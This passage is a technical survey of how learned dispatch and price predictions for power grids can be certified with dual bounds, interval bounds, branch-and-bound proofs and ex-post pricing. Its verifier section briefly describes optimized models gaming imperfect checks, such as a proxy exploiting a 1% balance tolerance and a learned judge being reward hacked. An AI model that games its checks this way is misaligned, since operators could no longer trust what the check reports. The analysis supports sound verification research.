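Without the small constant ε, the solver would sometimes divide by almost zero. But ε also makes d1 slightly too small, which puts the point just outside its cone. On a 14-bus grid, the reported objective rose steadily as ε increased. On the test grids generally, large values of ε pushed the objective well above the relaxation's true minimum. An operator who trusted that objective might accept an expensive dispatch as optimal.

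Their remedy is to process the solver's answer once before using it:

1. If d2 is close to zero, set all the dual variables in that group to zero.
2. Otherwise, recalculate d1 without ε.
3. Calculate the bound with every primal variable at whichever of its limits gives the lowest value.

The third step accounts for any remaining error in the dual equations, so the bound is valid for any ε and any solver tolerance. The final calculation still has some rounding error, but it is far smaller than a typical solver tolerance. Removing it completely requires calculating with fractions, as in the method of Oustry and colleagues.

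Processing took less than a millisecond on grids of 3 to 1,354 buses. When the solver Knitro supplied the dual variables, the bound matched the relaxation's minimum to two decimal places on the largest grid. When another solver, Ipopt, ran out of iterations on that grid, the bound was still valid but 18% below the relaxation's minimum. Neither comparison includes the gap between the relaxation's minimum and the AC optimum. The same steps would turn a neural network's predicted dual variables into a valid bound, though Rafiei and Chevalier didn't train one.

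### Interval bounds with thousands of outages

Outages raise a different difficulty. Security-constrained DC OPF is linear, so perfect certificates exist, but the problem can be too large for a solver's memory. Tekeler, Chevalier and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation*, bound it with a technique from neural network verification. They write the objective as a sequence of simple operations that starts from the output of each plant and the consumption of each flexible customer. The method then carries a range through each operation. If the inputs x have midpoints m and half-widths r, the results of a linear step satisfy:

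```
W m + b − |W| r  ≤  W x + b  ≤  W m + b + |W| r
```

Their problem maximizes market surplus, which is the value of power to customers minus generation costs and penalties for overloads and imbalances. An upper limit on surplus therefore serves the same purpose as a lower bound on cost elsewhere. On an 8,316-bus system with 6,289 possible outages, one time period took 23.8 seconds on average.

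Nobody knows how tight the bound was on that system, because the conventional solver couldn't provide an optimum to compare it with. Tekeler and colleagues measured tightness only on systems of up to 617 buses. The average gap for each system was below 3.98%, and the largest single gap was 22.56%, on a 617-bus case.

A 4% gap in surplus is also much weaker than it sounds. Suppose customers on the two-bus grid value power at $2,000/MWh, so that 150 MW is worth $300,000 an hour. The best surplus is $295,500, after $4,500 for generation. The interval method bounds each term separately, and finds that the customers' value is at most $300,000 and that the plants' costs and the penalties are at least zero. The resulting limit of $300,000 is only 1.5% too high, but its only bound on generation cost is zero, so an operator couldn't use it to decide whether $4,560 is a good price for this dispatch.

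The method is better at proving that every possible dispatch has a negative surplus, which is the case whenever the upper limit is negative. The cause is usually unavoidable violations. The upper limit was negative in at least one time period in 12 of the 25 cases on the 8,316-bus system. A planner could discard those periods without running a solver.

Adding weighted constraints to the objective before computing its range makes the bound much stronger. *GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this in a general solver for non-convex problems. Its smallest example minimizes x between 0 and 1, subject to x ≥ 1/2. The range of x alone gives a bound of 0. Adding the constraint with a weight of 1 turns the objective into x + (1/2 − x), which is 1/2 everywhere, so the bound rises to 1/2. The $4,500 bound on the two-bus grid comes from the same operation, with $20 and $50 as the weights. Predicted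 prices could therefore serve as weights in interval bounds, although the interval bounds for 6,289 outages don't yet include them.

### The search tree as a certificate

To close the gap a relaxation leaves, a solver has to split the problem into parts with branch and bound, the same kind of search that finds a trained model's worst case. It can discard any part that contains no feasible schedule, or none cheaper than the best found so far. The smallest value among the remaining parts' lower bounds and the best schedule's cost is always a valid lower bound for the whole problem. The gap shrinks as the search continues, and the operator can stop when it is small enough.

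With the 60 MW minimum at plant B, one split is enough. If b = 0, the line can't meet demand. If b = 1, plant B produces at least 60 MW, and a weighted sum of constraints shows the cost is at least $4,800. Together, these two short proofs close the $300 gap that no set of prices could. AC problems need a similar search that splits voltage ranges instead of yes-or-no choices. GEAR solved 421 of 505 continuous benchmark problems this way within three minutes each, compared with 401 for Gurobi, but the GEAR paper describes it as less suited to large structured models.

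The complete proof for a commitment problem is the whole tree, with a proof at the end of every branch, and it can be enormous. One 4,224-bus problem in *Evaluating a GPU-Enabled Solver for Scalable Unit Commitment in Large Power Grids* (Sharadga, Chehade and Mohammadi, 2026) has 116,154 yes-or-no variables and about 1.17 million constraints. A tree with 10,000 final branches and one weight per constraint on each would take up 93 gigabytes, though most of the weights would be zero. Finding the tree also takes time. In two of their scenarios on a 6,049-bus grid, neither a conventional solver nor a GPU-assisted one solved the problem within two hours.

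Solvers normally discard the tree and report only the final bound, so the operator has to trust their code. In 2017, Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy published a file format called VIPR, short for "verifying integer programming results", that preserves the proof. A VIPR file contains the original problem, the claim to prove, the known solutions and a list of derived constraints, with a reason for each one. All numbers are exact fractions. For the two-bus problem, the derivation would look like this:

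| Step | Derived constraint | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b ≤ 0 | Assumption |
| 2 | b ≥ 1 | Assumption |
| 3 | 0 ≥ 50 | Weighted sum of step 1, demand, line limit and plant B's maximum |
| 4 | Cost ≥ 4,800 | Weighted sum of step 2, demand and plant B's minimum |
| 5 | Cost ≥ 4,800 | b is a whole number, so step 1 or step 2 must hold |

Step 5 removes the assumptions, because the claim is true in one case and the other case is impossible. The format also allows rounding. If a sum of yes-or-no variables is at least 3.2, it must be at least 4. A small program can check all the steps in order without information about how the solver found them, but the time this takes is proportional to the length of the file.

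### Learned schedules

Learned models are good at proposing schedules but so far contribute little to this proof. Fritz, Makrides and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Fix*, tested several ways to use predictions on a simplified version of the Irish power system, without network limits. Each case covers 72 hours, and with 51 thermal plants that makes 3,672 hourly on/off decisions for those plants alone. A classifier compares the case with similar past ones and estimates the probability that each plant should be on. The program then fixes some decisions and gives the rest to a solver:

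| Decisions that the program fixes | Feasible schedules | Average gap | Largest gap | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, on if above 50% | 58 of 525 | 78.8% | 99.4% | 421 |
| Those above 90% or below 10% | All | 2.73% | 96.0% | 14 |
| Those above 99% or below 1% | All | 0.21% | 1.13% | 4 |
| Those beyond thresholds tuned for each plant | 524 of 525 | 0.48% | 6.63% | 21 |

Fixing every on/off decision produced only 58 feasible schedules in 525 tests, and those were very expensive. Many wrong decisions do no harm, but a single one can break a plant's minimum running time or leave too little capacity. Even if each of the 3,672 decisions were right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, all of them would be right in only 2.5% of cases.

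Leaving about a fifth of the decisions to the solver fixes most of these problems. For the last row of the table, Fritz and colleagues chose each plant's thresholds so that in every validation case, some schedule within 1% of the minimum cost was still possible. This approach won a 2025 competition on accelerating unit commitment. The 1% limit applies only to those validation cases, and the largest gap in the tests was 6.63%.

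The speedups also don't include a certificate. Fritz and colleagues calculated the gaps with a bound from a full solver run, which took a minute on average and almost 16 minutes in the worst case. The shorter run can't supply that bound, because fixing decisions shrinks the feasible set, whereas a relaxation enlarges it. Suppose demand on the two-bus grid falls to 90 MW and the program wrongly fixes plant B on. The solver then finds a dispatch of 30 MW and 60 MW for $3,600 and correctly reports a gap of zero for the restricted problem, even though plant A alone could have met demand for $1,800.

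An operator can still use a learned schedule safely by running the full solver alongside it only to get the bound. Day-ahead scheduling often leaves time for this. A bound from a relaxation of the full problem is quicker to get, and a dual proxy could supply it, but the gap then includes the relaxation's error.

The relaxation's error can be small even when a problem combines AC physics with on/off decisions. *Alternating Methods for Large-Scale AC Optimal Power Flow with Unit Commitment* (Brun, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used a conventional algorithm to solve such problems for up to 8,000 buses and 48 time periods, under time limits as short as ten minutes. The average gap between its schedules and a second-order cone bound was 1.33%, and this gap includes the errors of both the schedule and the relaxation. But the objective also counts the value of power to customers, so the same gap could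 be a much larger percentage of the generation cost alone.

### Limits from complexity theory

Long certificates may be unavoidable in the worst case. Unit commitment is hard even without a network. If each plant can run at only one output, the operator has to choose plants whose outputs add up exactly to demand, which is the NP-hard subset-sum problem. Brun and colleagues cite proofs that AC OPF is strongly NP-hard, meaning that it stays hard even when all the numbers in the data are small, and that it is NP-hard even on networks without loops.

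No algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time unless P equals NP, which is still an open question. Solvers can handle the cone relaxation efficiently, so if its minimum always equaled the AC minimum on networks without loops, they could solve an NP-hard problem efficiently. Unless P equals NP, the relaxation's minimum must therefore sometimes be lower than the AC minimum on these networks. Dropping the angle condition doesn't cause this difference, because one can calculate the angles line by line, so it must come from replacing = with ≤.

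In unit commitment, a cheaper schedule is a short proof that a claimed optimum is wrong. If every correct claim of optimality also had a short proof, NP would equal co-NP. Most researchers doubt that the two are equal, but nobody has proved that they differ.

Some arguments that a grid problem must take exponential time no longer hold. They relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem with yes-or-no variables, takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The weaker NP-hardness results never depended on the hypothesis, so they still stand.

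The refutation doesn't give operators a faster solver either. Translating a commitment problem into 3-SAT can add so many variables that the advantage disappears, and AC voltages are continuous, so they don't translate exactly. A less-than-exponential running time can also be too slow to be practical. With n = 100,000 yes-or-no variables, 2^√n steps is about 10^95.

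## What must be shown before the prices can be trusted?

Prices can be wrong even when the dispatch is optimal, so they need a separate check. In New England, locational prices determine what plants receive and what customers pay, according to ISO-NE training material (2024). They also determine congestion charges and payments to holders of financial transmission rights, which are contracts that pay the price difference between two places.

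### From dual variables to prices

The locational marginal price is the cost of serving one more megawatt-hour at a bus. Dual variables give this cost because the dual constraints don't involve demand. If the weights are valid at today's demand, they are also valid at any other demand, and the bound changes only through the term Σ r_b d_b. Let C(d) be the minimum cost at demand d, and suppose the weights are optimal there, so that the bound equals C(d). If demand at bus b changes by Δ, then:

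```
C(d + Δ at bus b)  ≥  C(d) + r_b Δ
```

With Δ = 1, this means that one more megawatt costs at least r_b, and with Δ = −1, that one megawatt less saves at most r_b. Usually the cost and the saving are equal, and r_b is exactly the marginal cost.

The formula from the dual proxy already splits the price in two:

```
r_b  =  λ  +  Σ_l PTDF_lb π_l
        energy    congestion
```

On the two-bus grid with B as the reference bus, λ is $50 and π is −30, so the price at A is 50 − 30 = $20. With A as the reference bus, λ is $20, and the price at B is 20 + 30 = $50. The prices are the same, but the split between energy and congestion depends on the reference bus. An operator who compares a model's predicted components with a solver's must therefore use the same reference bus for both.

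*Electricity Market Design and Efficient Pricing* (Hogan, 2014) adds a third part for losses. Suppose the line isn't full and 2% of the next megawatt sent from A is lost on the way. Serving one more megawatt at B then takes about 1.02 MW at A and costs $20.41. With A as the reference bus, the extra $0.41 is the loss component at B. The lossless linear program leaves this part out, so even its exact dual variables would be slightly wrong as prices in a market that charges for losses.

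### A nearly optimal dispatch has no prices of its own

A set of prices supports a dispatch if it meets these conditions:

- The price equals the cost of every plant that runs between its limits.
- The price is at least the cost of a plant at its maximum, and at most the cost of a plant at its minimum.
- A line with spare capacity adds nothing to any price.

*Online Energy Price Matrix Factorization for Power Grid Topology Tracking* (2014) shows that the optimal dispatch maximizes the sum of the plants' profits at the locational prices, so no plant could earn more at those prices by changing its output.

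No prices support the proposal of 98 MW and 52 MW. Both plants run between their limits, so the price must be $20 at A and $50 at B. But the line carries only 98 MW of its 100 MW capacity, so the two prices must be equal.

This holds beyond the example because a feasible dispatch with supporting prices meets all four KKT conditions, which makes it optimal in a linear problem. Any dispatch that costs even a cent more than the minimum therefore has no supporting prices. A proxy's dispatch almost always costs slightly too much, so the operator can't derive prices from it and has to get them from the dual of the original problem. For the two-bus grid, these prices are still $20 and $50, but they support a slightly different dispatch from the one the plants would follow.

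When a problem includes on/off decisions, even the optimal schedule may have no supporting prices, as Hogan explains.

### Small gaps and large bills

A dual proxy does supply prices, and the duality gap measures how good they are as a proof. But prices that are good enough for a proof can be far too inaccurate for a bill. Suppose demand at B is 101 MW. Plant A sends 100 MW, plant B makes the last megawatt, and the minimum cost is $2,050. The table compares the correct prices with a prediction of $20 at both buses:

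| Per hour | $20 at A, $50 at B | $20 at A, $20 at B |
|---|---|---|
| Dual bound | $2,050 | $2,020 |
| Gap of the optimal dispatch | $0 | $30 (1.5%) |
| Customers pay | $5,050 | $2,020 |
| Plant A receives | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Plant B receives | $50 | $20 |
| Congestion revenue | $3,000 | $0 |

The wrong prices prove that the dispatch is within 1.5% of the minimum cost, so they would pass a 2% test. But they lower the customers' bill by $3,030, about a hundred times the gap. The gap measures wasted cost, and most of a pricing error is a transfer. Here, congestion revenue also falls by $3,000, so only the remaining $30 appears in the gap.

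When demand is exactly 100 MW, even a gap of zero doesn't determine the price, because every price at B from $20 to $50 gives a gap of zero. The hourly bill can therefore be anything from $2,000 to $5,000. Costs alone can't show which amount is right, so the market needs a rule for choosing the price.

Such ties occur when limits coincide. *Strategic Pricing in Electricity Markets with Pollution Constraints* (2026) proves that the multipliers in its market model are unique unless the weighted capacities of some set of plants add up exactly to a fixed total. *Price-Aware Deep Learning for Electricity Markets* (Dvorkin and Fioretto, 2023) states that prices are unique if each plant's marginal cost rises with output, but that condition isn't always enough. If plant A's marginal cost rose to $22 at 100 MW and plant B's started at $50, any price at B from $22 to $50 would still be optimal.

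Exact ties are rare in practice, but they matter because traders can look for them. In *Multiple Market-Clearing Prices, Electricity Market Design and Price Manipulation*, Hogan (2012) discusses transactions made only to move a price and profit from another contract. At 100 MW on the two-bus grid, a trader could buy one extra megawatt at B, push the price there to $50, and collect on a financial transmission right. Ties also complicate training, because a solver returns only one of the valid prices, so a network trained on solved examples may learn an arbitrary choice.

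Researchers knew of a similar instability long before learned dispatch. Day-ahead schedules are usually only close to optimal, because solvers stop once the optimality gap is small. *Pricing in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets with Near-Optimal Unit Commitment* (Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, 2018) describes earlier findings that prices can behave erratically even as schedules approach the optimum, potentially transferring large amounts of wealth. Their later paper notes that those earlier studies all used the same pricing model, so the instability may be avoidable.

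### The gap as forgone profit

The duality gap still shows something useful about prices. For any dispatch that balances supply and demand, customers' payments go either to plants or into congestion revenue. A plant's revenue covers its cost and leaves a profit, which may be negative. So:

```
cost of the dispatch = customers' payments − plants' profits − congestion revenue
```

The dual bound has the same form, but with the highest profit each plant could earn at the quoted prices and the highest congestion revenue the lines could bring in:

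```
dual bound = customers' payments − highest profits − highest congestion revenue
```

For generator g, the highest profit is Pmax_g u_g − Pmin_g v_g, using the weights from the completion formula. For line l, the highest revenue is F_l |π_l|. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives:

```
duality gap = profits forgone by plants + shortfall in congestion revenue
```

For the proposal of 98 MW and 52 MW at prices of $20 and $48, customers pay 150 × 48 = $7,200. Plant A receives $1,960 and plant B receives $2,496, which leaves $2,744 in congestion revenue:

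| Per hour | Actual | Highest at these prices | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of plant A | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Profit of plant B | −$104 | $0 | $104 |
| Congestion revenue | $2,744 | $2,800 | $56 |
| Duality gap | | | $160 |

These are the same amounts as the weights times slacks found earlier, but now each has an owner.

No term can be negative, so none can exceed the total. If the gap is $160, no plant that takes the prices as given can gain more than $160 an hour by ignoring its instruction. Each owner can also check its own line of the table using only its price, cost, limits and instruction. This part of the third claim is as easy to verify as the second.

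The standard way to deal with what remains is to pay a producer its forgone profit if it follows the dispatch within a set tolerance, according to *Utilizing the redundant constraints for the uplift payment elimination* (2019). Such a payment outside the market price is called uplift. Markets usually pay only the part that covers actual losses, through make-whole payments, and rely on penalties to deter plants from chasing other profits, according to *Pricing Optimal Outcomes in Coupled and Non-Convex Markets* (2022). Plant B would get its $104 under either rule.

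With small uplift payments, very different prices can support the same dispatch. In the 101 MW example, a price of $20 everywhere requires only a $30 payment to plant B. All plants would then follow their instructions, but anyone deciding where to build a plant or a factory couldn't tell from the prices that the line is full. A small gap is therefore good evidence that plants will comply, but it does little to show that the prices reflect the cost of serving each place.

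The identity relies on the dispatch problem being convex for the best prices to bring the gap to zero. For AC networks, *The Hybrid Transmission Grid Architecture* (2017) warns that the dual variables may not match the locational prices at all when the duality gap isn't zero.

### Bracketing the true price

An operator who needs more than this can bound the true price directly. By the inequality at the start of this section, the correct price at a bus can't exceed the average cost of the next Δ megawatts there, or be less than the average saving from removing Δ megawatts. The operator doesn't know these minimum costs exactly, but certified values are enough. Let L be a dual bound at the actual demand, and let U be the cost of any feasible dispatch at a different demand. Then:

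```
(L(d) − U(d − Δ)) / Δ   ≤   true price   ≤   (U(d + Δ) − L(d)) / Δ
```

At the original demand of 150 MW, the imperfect prices of $20 and $48 give a bound of $4,400. One feasible dispatch meets a demand of 100 MW for $2,000, and another meets 200 MW for $7,000. These figures prove, without a solver, that the true price at B is between (4,400 − 2,000)/50 = $48 and (7,000 − 4,400)/50 = $52.

The same test detects the bad prices at 101 MW. With the $2,020 bound and steps of 50 MW, it gives a price range of $20 to $50.60, so the operator would know that the certificate doesn't determine the price. With the exact bound of $2,050 and a step of 1 MW, both ends of the range are $50.

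Computing time shouldn't be an obstacle, since each bus needs only two more proposed dispatches and a proxy can produce thousands in a fraction of a second. The obstacle is the size of the gap. On a grid with an hourly cost of $1 million, a bound that is 1% too low is off by $10,000. With a step of 1,000 MW, this error widens the price range by $10 per megawatt-hour on each side. With a step of 100 MW, already large for a single bus, it widens the range by $100. To determine a price to within $1 with the 100 MW step, the combined error in the bound and the costs could be at most $100, or 0.01% of the hourly cost. The 1% and 2% tolerances that make learned dispatch fast are far too loose for this.

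### Experiments with learned prices

Most experiments have compared learned prices with a solver's instead of certifying them. *Machine Learning for Electricity Market Clearing* (2022) trains a network to guess which lines are full on a 118-bus grid. A set of linear equations then gives both the dispatch and the prices. The paper checks the results against three properties that correct prices should have. Revenue adequacy means that customers pay at least as much as plants receive, and cost recovery means that every plant's revenue covers its cost. The third is strong duality. The table shows the share of test samples that passed as the random variation in load increased:

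| Standard deviation of loads | Revenue adequacy | Strong duality | Cost recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 80.8% |
| 5% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 35.2% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 6.0% |

The strong duality results are less reassuring than they look, because the test only checks that supply equals demand and that the lines with nonzero weights are exactly full. The linear equations impose both conditions whether or not the network predicted the right lines. They also set the price equal to marginal cost for every plant whose output they determine, so the failures of cost recovery probably come from plants whose output the method had fixed in advance.

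Ferrando and colleagues extended the approach in 2023 to a 1,814-bus model of the New York grid. Their neural network also predicts which plants are at a limit, where customers lose supply and which wind farms have to reduce output. They gave constraints with large dual variables more weight in training, because mistakes on those constraints distort prices the most. In most of their test settings, over 90% of buses had acceptable average price errors. Solving the equations took 0.04 to 0.05 seconds, a modest improvement on the 0.11 to 0.13 seconds Gurobi took.

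The exception was a February midnight with low demand and a lot of wind. At high noise levels, some price errors exceeded $30,000 per megawatt-hour, and these coincided with mistakes about which wind farms were curtailed. In other cases, too, the largest errors clustered at buses around a misclassified line or wind farm. A price depends on which limits bind, so one mistake about whether a limit binds can replace an ordinary fuel cost with a penalty or an even larger number.

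Revenue adequacy held in every sample of that midnight case despite the enormous errors, and only 0.82% of the adjustable plants failed the cost recovery test. An operator who relied on these two properties would have missed most of the problem. For example, suppose a model returns the optimal dispatch of 100 MW and 50 MW for the two-bus grid, with prices of $20 at A and $500 at B. Customers pay more than the plants receive and both plants cover their costs, so the prices pass both tests. But at $500, plant B would earn another $67,500 an hour by running at 200 MW instead of 50 MW. The duality gap includes that forgone profit, so a gap test would reject these prices.

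Jami, Kardoš and colleagues (2023), in *AI Driven Near Real-time Locational Marginal Pricing Method*, skipped the equations and predicted prices directly on grids of up to 1,888 buses. Their models were four to five orders of magnitude faster than a conventional solver, with average errors within 6%. Accuracy hardly changed when they cut line capacities by 10%, but they explain that few of their cases reached the grid's limits. Prices are easy to predict when no line is full. A model that is always 6% off can also have the same average error as one that is usually exact but occasionally misses a full line.

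Even a perfect solver returns wrong prices if its input is wrong. Dvorkin and Fioretto trained networks to forecast a wind farm's output and then solved the market problem with the forecasts. On a 118-bus grid with a 500 MW wind farm, a typical forecast error of 2.29 MWh caused a typical price error of $3.59 per megawatt-hour, which rose to $11.32 in the worst tenth of cases. Most of the error was at a few buses. They then put the market problem inside the network as its last layer, so that training could reduce price errors as well as forecast errors. The typical price error fell to $2.88 per megawatt-hour, although the forecast error rose to 2.60 MWh.

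Newer work still does not fully show that predicted prices are correct. *Partially-Supervised Neural Network Model For Quadratic Multiparametric Programming* (2025) predicts the dual variables of DC OPF with one subnetwork and uses another to get the solution. The exact formulas of Beylunioğlu and colleagues cover 71 dual variables as well as the dispatch, but only on a 57-bus grid. Klamkin and colleagues handle far larger grids, but they accept an answer based on its optimality gap. The 101 MW example shows that passing this test is not enough to justify billing anyone at the predicted prices.

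*Differentiable Electricity-Market Clearing for Gradient-Based Planning* (2026) builds on the idea of a market layer. Its method plans where to place electricity demand by calculating how each change affects locational prices. It still solves the market problem in every operating state each time it evaluates a plan, which is slower than using a learned price model, but means that its prices come from a solver.

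### Setting prices after the dispatch

Plants never follow instructions exactly, so operators had to price imperfect dispatches long before neural networks. One solution is ex-post pricing, which sets prices by solving a small optimization around the actual dispatch. Hogan describes the aim as finding the prices that would apply if the actual dispatch were as close as possible to optimal.

Ott (2003), in *Experience with PJM Market Operation, System Design, and Implementation*, explains how PJM did this at the time. Every five minutes, the software estimated the state of the grid from measurements. It then selected the plants that were following instructions, which included a requirement that output be no more than 110% of the requested level. All other plants stayed fixed at their measured output and couldn't set the price. For the selected plants, the software solved a small linear program:

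```
minimize    Σ (offer price) × (change in output)
subject to  the changes add up to zero
            each change stays within a narrow band
            no listed line carries more than it does now
```

The dual variables of this program gave the prices. A final check compared the price at each selected plant with its offer and its instruction, and alerted the operator to any inconsistency.

The last constraint is the important one for a learned dispatch because it replaces the line's limit with its current flow. In the earlier example of 98 MW and 52 MW, with the line on the list, plant A can't increase its output because the flow may not rise above 98 MW, so the program leaves the dispatch unchanged. Its dual variables give prices of $20 at A and $50 at B. The contradiction disappears because the proposal is optimal for a line with a capacity of 98 MW, and the prices happen to be correct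 for the real line too.

But the program doesn't determine which lines belong on the list. In PJM's system, the list came from the conventional dispatch software, and a proxy that returns only a dispatch doesn't supply one. If the operator leaves the line off, the program shifts output from B to A until one plant reaches the edge of its band, and the other plant sets a single price for both buses. That price is $20 if B reaches its edge first and $50 if A does. If both reach their edges together, any price in between is possible. The bill would then depend on an arbitrary software setting.

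Listing a line that isn't limiting is just as harmful. Suppose demand at B is 90 MW and a proxy outputs a dispatch of 88 MW at A and 2 MW at B. The line has room for all 90 MW, so the correct price is $20 everywhere and the dispatch wastes $60 an hour. An operator used to a solver's dispatches might see the expensive plant running, conclude that the line must be limiting, and list it. Ex-post pricing would then set the price at B to $50 and raise the customers' bill from $1,800 to $4,500. A small error in the dispatch would cause a large error in the prices, even though the prices would look consistent with the dispatch.

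The operator can catch this by calculating the duality gap with the line's actual limit of 100 MW instead of its current flow. At prices of $20 and $50, the 12 MW of unused capacity creates a gap of 12 × $30 = $360, or 24% of the $1,500 dual bound. The same test gives a gap of only 1.3% for the proposal of 98 MW and 52 MW. Ex-post prices therefore need to be checked against the original problem, just as a network's prices do.

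The list also mattered in practice in New England. Zheng and Litvinov (2006), in *Ex Post Pricing in the Co-Optimized Energy and Reserve Market*, found that pricing reserves together with energy required complex rules and heuristics to keep the binding constraints consistent. According to the operator's 2013 market report, which Hogan quotes, the ex-post prices differed most from the dispatch software's prices when a reserve constraint was binding. The report concluded that the software's prices had become reliable enough to make the separate calculation unnecessary. New York's current tariff, NYISO's *Market Administration and Control Area Services Tariff* (2025), uses an ex-ante calculation.

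Some pricing methods adjust the prices to reduce side payments. *Optimal Uniform Pricing for Multi-Interval Dispatch without Make-Whole Uplifts* (2026) keeps the dispatch fixed and adds the same amount to every price, just enough that no plant needs a make-whole payment. Congestion charges stay the same because the differences between prices don't change. This method would raise the predicted prices of $20 and $48 by $2, to $22 and $50. Plant B would break even, but customers would pay $300 more to avoid a payment of $104. The duality gap would grow from $160 to $260 because plant A would now want to produce more. The price difference between the buses would still be $28 instead of $30, so the adjustment wouldn't correct the network's congestion error.

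A different objective would correct it. *On Ex Post Pricing in the Real-Time Electricity Market* (Zheng and Litvinov, 2011) proposes choosing prices that are as consistent as possible with plants' actual outputs, and one of its measures compares each plant's behavior with its most profitable response. Suppose an operator minimized the total forgone profit plus the shortfall in congestion revenue, using the real limits. By the identity, that total is the cost of the dispatch minus the dual bound. Because that cost is already fixed, minimizing the total maximizes the bound and gives a set of optimal prices for the original problem, however poor the dispatch was. The operator would still need a rule for breaking ties. However, this calculation is the full dual problem, which takes about as long as solving the dispatch problem conventionally.

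For ordinary economic dispatch, an operator can wait that long. Plants need their instructions within minutes, but the bills come later, and the conventional solver takes only seconds on large grids. Markets already allow for late corrections. A draft manual from PJM (2020) lists failures, such as stale offers or a breakdown of the price calculator, after which PJM may recalculate prices. An operator could therefore send out a learned dispatch at once and take the prices from a solver shortly afterwards. The delay is a problem for batteries and flexible customers because they respond to the current price.

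## How does this compare with other AI outputs that are trusted because they can be checked?

The accept-or-solve method of Klamkin and colleagues follows a pattern much older than neural networks. An untrusted generator proposes an answer, and a small trusted verifier accepts or rejects it. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) points out that an error in the generator can make a check fail but can't make a false statement pass. Errors in the generator therefore waste time, but a wrong answer is accepted only if the verifier is faulty.

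### Program checking and certifying algorithms

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a theory of this pattern in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (1989). Tests cover only a sample of a program's inputs, and proving a whole program correct is usually very hard. Blum and Kannan proposed checking only the answer the user has just received, so that a program that fails on other inputs can still be useful. Their checkers must take much less time than the program, so they can't simply solve the problem again.

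Rūsiņš Freivalds had already found a check of this kind for matrix multiplication in the 1970s. If a program returns C as the product of two n × n matrices A and B, the checker picks a vector r of random zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes 3n² multiplications, whereas the standard method of computing the product takes n³. If C is wrong, each random vector reveals the error with probability at least one half, so the chance that 20 vectors all miss it is less than one in a million. For n = 10,000, the 20 tests take 6 billion multiplications instead of a trillion.

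Freivalds' check needs only the program's answer. Many other answers are hard to check on their own, so a certifying algorithm also returns a witness, or certificate. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues survey such algorithms in *Certifying Algorithms* (2011). Suppose someone wants to divide the buses of a grid into two groups so that every line joins buses from different groups. If this is possible, the witness is the division itself. If not, the witness is a loop with an odd number of lines, which proves the division impossible because buses can't alternate between two groups all the way around such a loop.

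Mehlhorn and Näher learned the value of witnesses from a bug in LEDA, their software library. One of its programs decides whether a network can be drawn without any lines crossing. The program reported that one network had no such drawing, but a user sent them the network with one. Later versions return a drawing with each "yes" and, with each "no", a part of the network that can't be drawn without crossings.

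A linear solver that returns dual variables is also a certifying algorithm, with those variables as its witness. A dual proxy offers slightly less because its witness, though always valid, may be too weak to prove that a good dispatch is good. The operator therefore still needs a fallback solver.

### Three conditions for a good verifier

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) sets three conditions for a verifier used in training language models. It must be sound, meaning that it accepts only what is true. Checking an answer must take far less computation than producing one. The verifier must also be robust under optimization, so that even a generator trained against it can't systematically get false answers accepted.

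Reddy M and Karmakar show why the last condition matters with an experiment on tiny programs, each made of four operations such as adding one or squaring. A program's true score is the share of eight test points on which it gives the right output. One verifier runs each program to get this score, and the other is a trained model that predicts it from the program's operations and their order. They used each verifier to pick the best of N random programs. A single random program scored 0.079 on average. At N = 2,048, the verifier that runs the programs picked ones that scored 0.831. The trained verifier's picks were best at around N = 512, then got worse, and scored only 0.104 at N = 2,048, although its predicted scores kept rising. Having more programs to choose from mostly gave it more chances to pick one whose score it overestimated.

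Here is how three ways of judging a learned dispatch compare on these conditions:

| | Sound for a single dispatch | Cheap | Robust under optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility check | Yes, for the constraints it includes | Yes, though slower for AC power flow and outages | Yes, up to its tolerance |
| Dual bound | Yes, for a feasible dispatch and the operator's own data | Yes, once a model supplies the prices | Yes |
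| Measured average gap | No | Only after a solver has solved every test case | No |

A proxy trained to minimize cost will tend to use all the tolerance a feasibility check allows, so the check is robust only up to that tolerance. Suppose the operator of the two-bus grid accepts an imbalance of 1%, or 1.5 MW. The proxy could then learn to propose 100 MW at A and 48.5 MW at B. This costs $4,425 an hour, $75 less than the cheapest dispatch that meets all demand. This proxy would leave a shortage every time, whereas ordinary prediction errors would sometimes leave a surplus.

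The shortage also distorts the cost check. With a dual bound of $4,400, the optimal dispatch has a gap of 2.3% and fails a 2% test, while the dispatch that is 1.5 MW short has a gap of 0.6% and passes. The operator can prevent this by repairing the balance before calculating the gap.

Training against the dual bound, as Klamkin and colleagues do, is harmless if the dispatch is exactly feasible. Bad prices can't produce a small gap for a costly dispatch, so a small gap always means the dispatch's cost is close to the minimum. A learned judge doesn't offer this guarantee, which is the main difference between it and a dual bound.

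A measured average gap isn't sound for a single dispatch, because a low average can hide a very expensive case. Optimization adds a second problem when researchers train many versions of a model and keep the one with the best test score, because part of its lead is luck. Reddy M and Karmakar calculate the loss for a simple case in which the measured score and the true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ:

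```
expected true quality of the pick = ρ × expected score of the pick
```

Both are measured in standard deviations above the average. With a correlation of 0.5, someone would have to choose among nearly 600 candidates to do as well as a perfect measure does with 10. This is only an illustration, because the correlation predicted the size of the loss poorly in experiments with less tidy distributions.

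### Machine-checked mathematics

In mathematics, the verifier is a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. It meets all three conditions as far as the formal statement is concerned. In ARIA's terms, a proof from a trusted kernel is hard to "reward hack" because it has to hold in all cases and not just the tested ones, as David Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). (ARIA is a British research funding agency.)

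If Lean accepts an AI-written proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. But the statement may not be the one the author meant to prove, and only someone who understands the subject can judge that.

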